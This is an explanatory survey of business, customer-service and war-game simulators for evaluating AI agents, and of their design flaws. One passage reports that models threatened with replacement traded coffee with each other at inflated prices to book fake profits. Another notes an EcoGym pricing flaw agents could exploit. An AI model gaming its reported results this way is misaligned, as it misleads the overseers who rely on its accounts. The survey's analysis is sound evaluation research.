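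Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. It runs for a simulated year and scores the final bank balance, so an agent no longer gets credit for unsold stock. It also adds suppliers who overcharge and customers who demand refunds. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

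### Three newer business simulators

Other teams have since changed the market itself. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an open version of the vending task and two other businesses. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) has several firms trade with one another, and *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits part of its customer model to sales records.

| Simulator | Where the demand numbers come from | What an agent can learn |
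|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | A language model | To order, restock and keep going |
| EcoGym | A language model, within set ranges | That similar products take sales from one another |
| CoffeeBench | The designers | To bargain with firms that pursue their own profit |
| AutoVend | Sales records, plus assumed price effects | Which products suit which location |

**EcoGym.** The prompt for EcoGym's hidden market tells a language model to use an elasticity of −1 for necessities such as bread, −2 for daily goods such as fruit, and −3 for treats. It describes these values as five times the original ones and cuts base demand to a tenth of its earlier level. Hu and colleagues cite no outside statistic for either change. The demand for a group of products is:

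demand = seasonal base × (average price / reference price)^elasticity

The prompt sets the reference price equal to the wholesale price. Suppose every product in a group costs $1 wholesale and the seasonal base is 10 units a day. The expected daily profit, before noise and rounding, is:

| Price | Necessities (−1) | Daily goods (−2) | Treats (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $3.33 | $2.22 | $1.48 |
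| $2 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| $5 | $8.00 | $1.60 | $0.32 |
| $10 | $9.00 | $0.90 | $0.09 |

Profit is highest at a price of $2 for daily goods and $1.50 for treats, but for necessities it always rises with the price. EcoGym makes this worse by adding random noise after the effect of price, so a product can sell by chance at any price. If the noise has a standard deviation of one unit, customers would buy a $1,000 loaf of bread on about 31% of days. The printed equations contain no price limit, although the program may have one. The published scores give no sign that an agent exploited this flaw, but a designer could find it by testing one absurdly high price.

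In EcoGym's vending task, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 11,300 and Gemini 3 Flash about 5,700. Giving Flash an extra memory for recent steps raised its score to about 10,100. Like Vending-Bench, the task seems to measure record-keeping at least as much as business judgement.

In CoffeeBench, two farms, two roasters and two shops trade coffee for 90 simulated days. The tested model runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. A formula sets shoppers' demand, which falls to zero at a maximum price, $30 a kilogram for ordinary coffee. The formula also applies the price effect to the random noise in demand, so noise can't produce sales once the price reaches the maximum.

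A four-fold rise in demand during a festival gives firms a reason to change their prices. Ignoring regular customers and weekday effects, a single shop that paid $15 a kilogram and could always restock would do best to charge $22.50 at any level of demand. At that price, it would sell about 20 kilograms on an ordinary day and could sell 80 on a festival day. But the farms grow only enough beans for about 51 kilograms of roasted coffee a day, so without stockpiles the best festival price is about $25.

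Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, averaging $15,925 over three runs, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. A simple scripted roaster earned $3,163, more than three of the eight models. Sonnet offered an average of 15% below the asking price for beans, compared with 2–9% for the other models. Much of its profit came at the farms' expense, and Sugiura and colleagues warn that this tactic depends on farms having only two roasters to sell to.

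Another experiment tested how agents behave under pressure. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, one of four models ran the rival, and both were told they would be replaced if they missed a profit target. In some runs, the two firms sold each other a kilogram of coffee at a wildly inflated price. Each booked its sale as profit and kept its purchase on the books as valuable stock. This happened in 6 of 12 runs when the simulator left such stock at its purchase price, but in only 1 of 12 when it revalued the stock at market prices at the end. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to trade this way under both accounting rules.

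In AutoVend, the agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days, and each visit to restock a machine costs money. Shi and colleagues used records of 220,128 sales from 99 real machines to estimate how popular each product is and how sales vary. They then tested the fitted model on eight weeks of data left out of the fitting. Its predicted total sales were within 0.7% of the real figure. The weekly error per machine was 47%, compared with 56% for carrying forward recent sales.

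This test says nothing about prices. The designers chose the price elasticities, between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the location, and state that they did not validate them. The effect of a price change also depends on what else is on the shelf. If W is the total appeal of the products and U is the weight given to buying nothing, expected sales are proportional to:

U × W / (U + W)

A higher price reduces W, but this hardly affects sales if W is much larger than U. With the published numbers, doubling every price would change the number of units sold as follows:

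| Shelf | Elasticity 2.4 | Elasticity 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical real shelf | −58% | −77% |
| Full shelf of the most appealing products | −11% | −23% |

An agent with a full, popular shelf could therefore double its prices and keep most of its customers, unless the benchmark's pricing limits prevent it. Real customers might go to a shop instead. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most profitable agent, had the fullest shelves and the best selection of products. It also lost about 30 yuan per machine per day to poor pricing, compared with 1 to 4 yuan for the other agents, which fits this pattern.

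GPT-6.1 Sol finished with about 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for a rule-based program that restocked each week and tested small price changes. The other four models finished between 92,000 and 148,000, so most of the models managed stock worse than a standard method. This comparison doesn't show how any of them would do with real customers who respond to prices differently from the simulated ones.

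### A shop with real customers

In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system. The shop lost money. Its worst losses came from metal cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke and the agent then sold below cost.

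Customers did many things for which the Vending-Bench formula has no term:

- They talked the agent into discount codes and free products, and other customers then asked for the same.
- They requested unusual goods, so demand depended on conversations as well as on the products in stock.
- One pointed out that the agent was charging $3 for a drink that employees could take free from a nearby fridge.
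- One offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent did not take up the offer.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking costs and customers, and another agent acted as chief executive. The business mostly stopped losing money, but customers still found ways to mislead the agent running it. One employee nearly persuaded that agent to agree to a contract for future deliveries of onions, a type of trade that US law has banned since 1958.

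Project Vend's real shop had different products, prices and tools from the Vending-Bench simulator, and nobody ran the same set of agents in both. Project Vend therefore can't show whether Vending-Bench ranks models correctly. It does show which behaviour the simulator lacks, and a designer could add some of it, for example by having simulated customers share discount codes.

### Simulated callers in customer service

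Two teams ran one agent with both simulated users and people. They used τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. A second language model usually plays the customer, following written instructions, such as to book a particular flight. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and gives the customer any information the task requires.

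In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. The researchers ran all 165 tasks three times, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Part of that gap comes from picking the highest of many results, but sampling error in the human figure is only about two percentage points.

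The simulated customers were easier to help. They gave more details at once and were less likely to blame the agent for mistakes. GPT-4o's style as a customer was also very different from people's:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A lower success rate for the agent does not prove that a simulator is more realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions. When they gave another simulator a more human personality, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

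The database check used to measure success also had problems. Of the conversations it marked as failed, people considered 71% successful, and of those it marked as successful, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. A more realistic simulated customer would not correct this, because the check is a separate part of the simulator.

### Which users a simulator represents

An average success rate can also hide differences between tasks and between people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each task five times with a simulated user, then selected three tasks at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, so the average simulated success rate for the 18 tasks was 50%.

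With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to its overall rate with simulated users. However, the average gap within the six difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points, because errors in opposite directions cancelled in the overall figure. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

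Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so success rates on some tasks in the 0% group were likely to rise in any new test. Fresh simulated runs would have separated this selection effect from the difference between people and simulators. The selection effect less easily explains the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because the average simulated success rate across all the shop tasks was about 68%.

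The agent also did better with some groups of people than with others:

| US participants | Success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

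The difference between the two dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The estimate in the last row is the least certain because it covers only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance. A company that tested its agent only with the simulated user would have missed the difference between dialect groups.

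An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers test their agents with different user models, a nine-point difference in their results may come entirely from the user models.

People in both studies were playing a role and had no real money or flight at stake, so actual customers might be less patient or give different information. The human results are still a better reference than results from another language model.

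### War games with fixed consequences

In some simulators, designers also decide how much harm an action does. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. A fixed table determined how each action changed quantities such as a country's military strength, and another language model described the consequences in words.

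All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. To compare the models, the team gave each type of action a score:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Ordinary diplomacy | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

Comparisons of total scores depend on the score assigned to each action. Ten acts of posturing score 40, more than the 28 for one violent attack. If posturing scored 2 instead of 4, the ten acts would score 20 and the order would reverse. A count of nuclear attacks doesn't use the scores, but it still depends on which other actions the designers offered.

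The table of consequences could explain why conflicts grow after the first day, but not a model's choices on the first day itself, when no action has had a consequence yet. For example, if an arms build-up makes a country stronger with little harm to its economy, the others have more reason to respond in kind. A designer could test this by repeating the game with smaller benefits from military action. The same model played all eight countries, so the results don't show how it would respond to a more cautious opponent.

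Later studies changed some of these conditions. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in individual actions. The comparison helps separate the models' tendencies from the effects of the scenario, although the experts were also playing a game. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them. They chose from an ordered list of options, from surrender to full nuclear war, so here too the list may have influenced how often they used the weapons.

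### The case for comparing agents this way

Benchmark designers can defend these simplifications by arguing that every agent gets the same starting money, rules and customers, so comparisons are fair even if the dollar amounts are unrealistic. Sugiura and colleagues make no claim about performance in real businesses. Simulators are also cheap. A full CoffeeBench run with six firms costs about $124 in model fees. Researchers can also repeat a run with one condition changed, which is impossible in a real market.

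CoffeeBench offers some evidence for this defence. When a weaker model ran the other five firms, the five agents tested finished in the same order, although the leaders' profits rose sharply. When the agents ran a farm or a shop instead of a roaster, the same three still led, but their order changed. The ranking was therefore more stable than the profits, at least within this simulator.

Equal conditions don't guarantee a fair comparison, however, because an unrealistic customer can help one agent more than another. For example, if only one of two customer-service agents is good at asking for missing details, simulated users who supply every detail at once would hide the difference. The human trials on τ-bench show that simulated success rates are inaccurate, but they can't show whether simulators also rank agents wrongly, because each trial had people talk to only one agent.

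Zhou and colleagues recommend first using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking holds. At success rates near 64%, detecting a 10-point gap between two agents would take about 185 human conversations with each.
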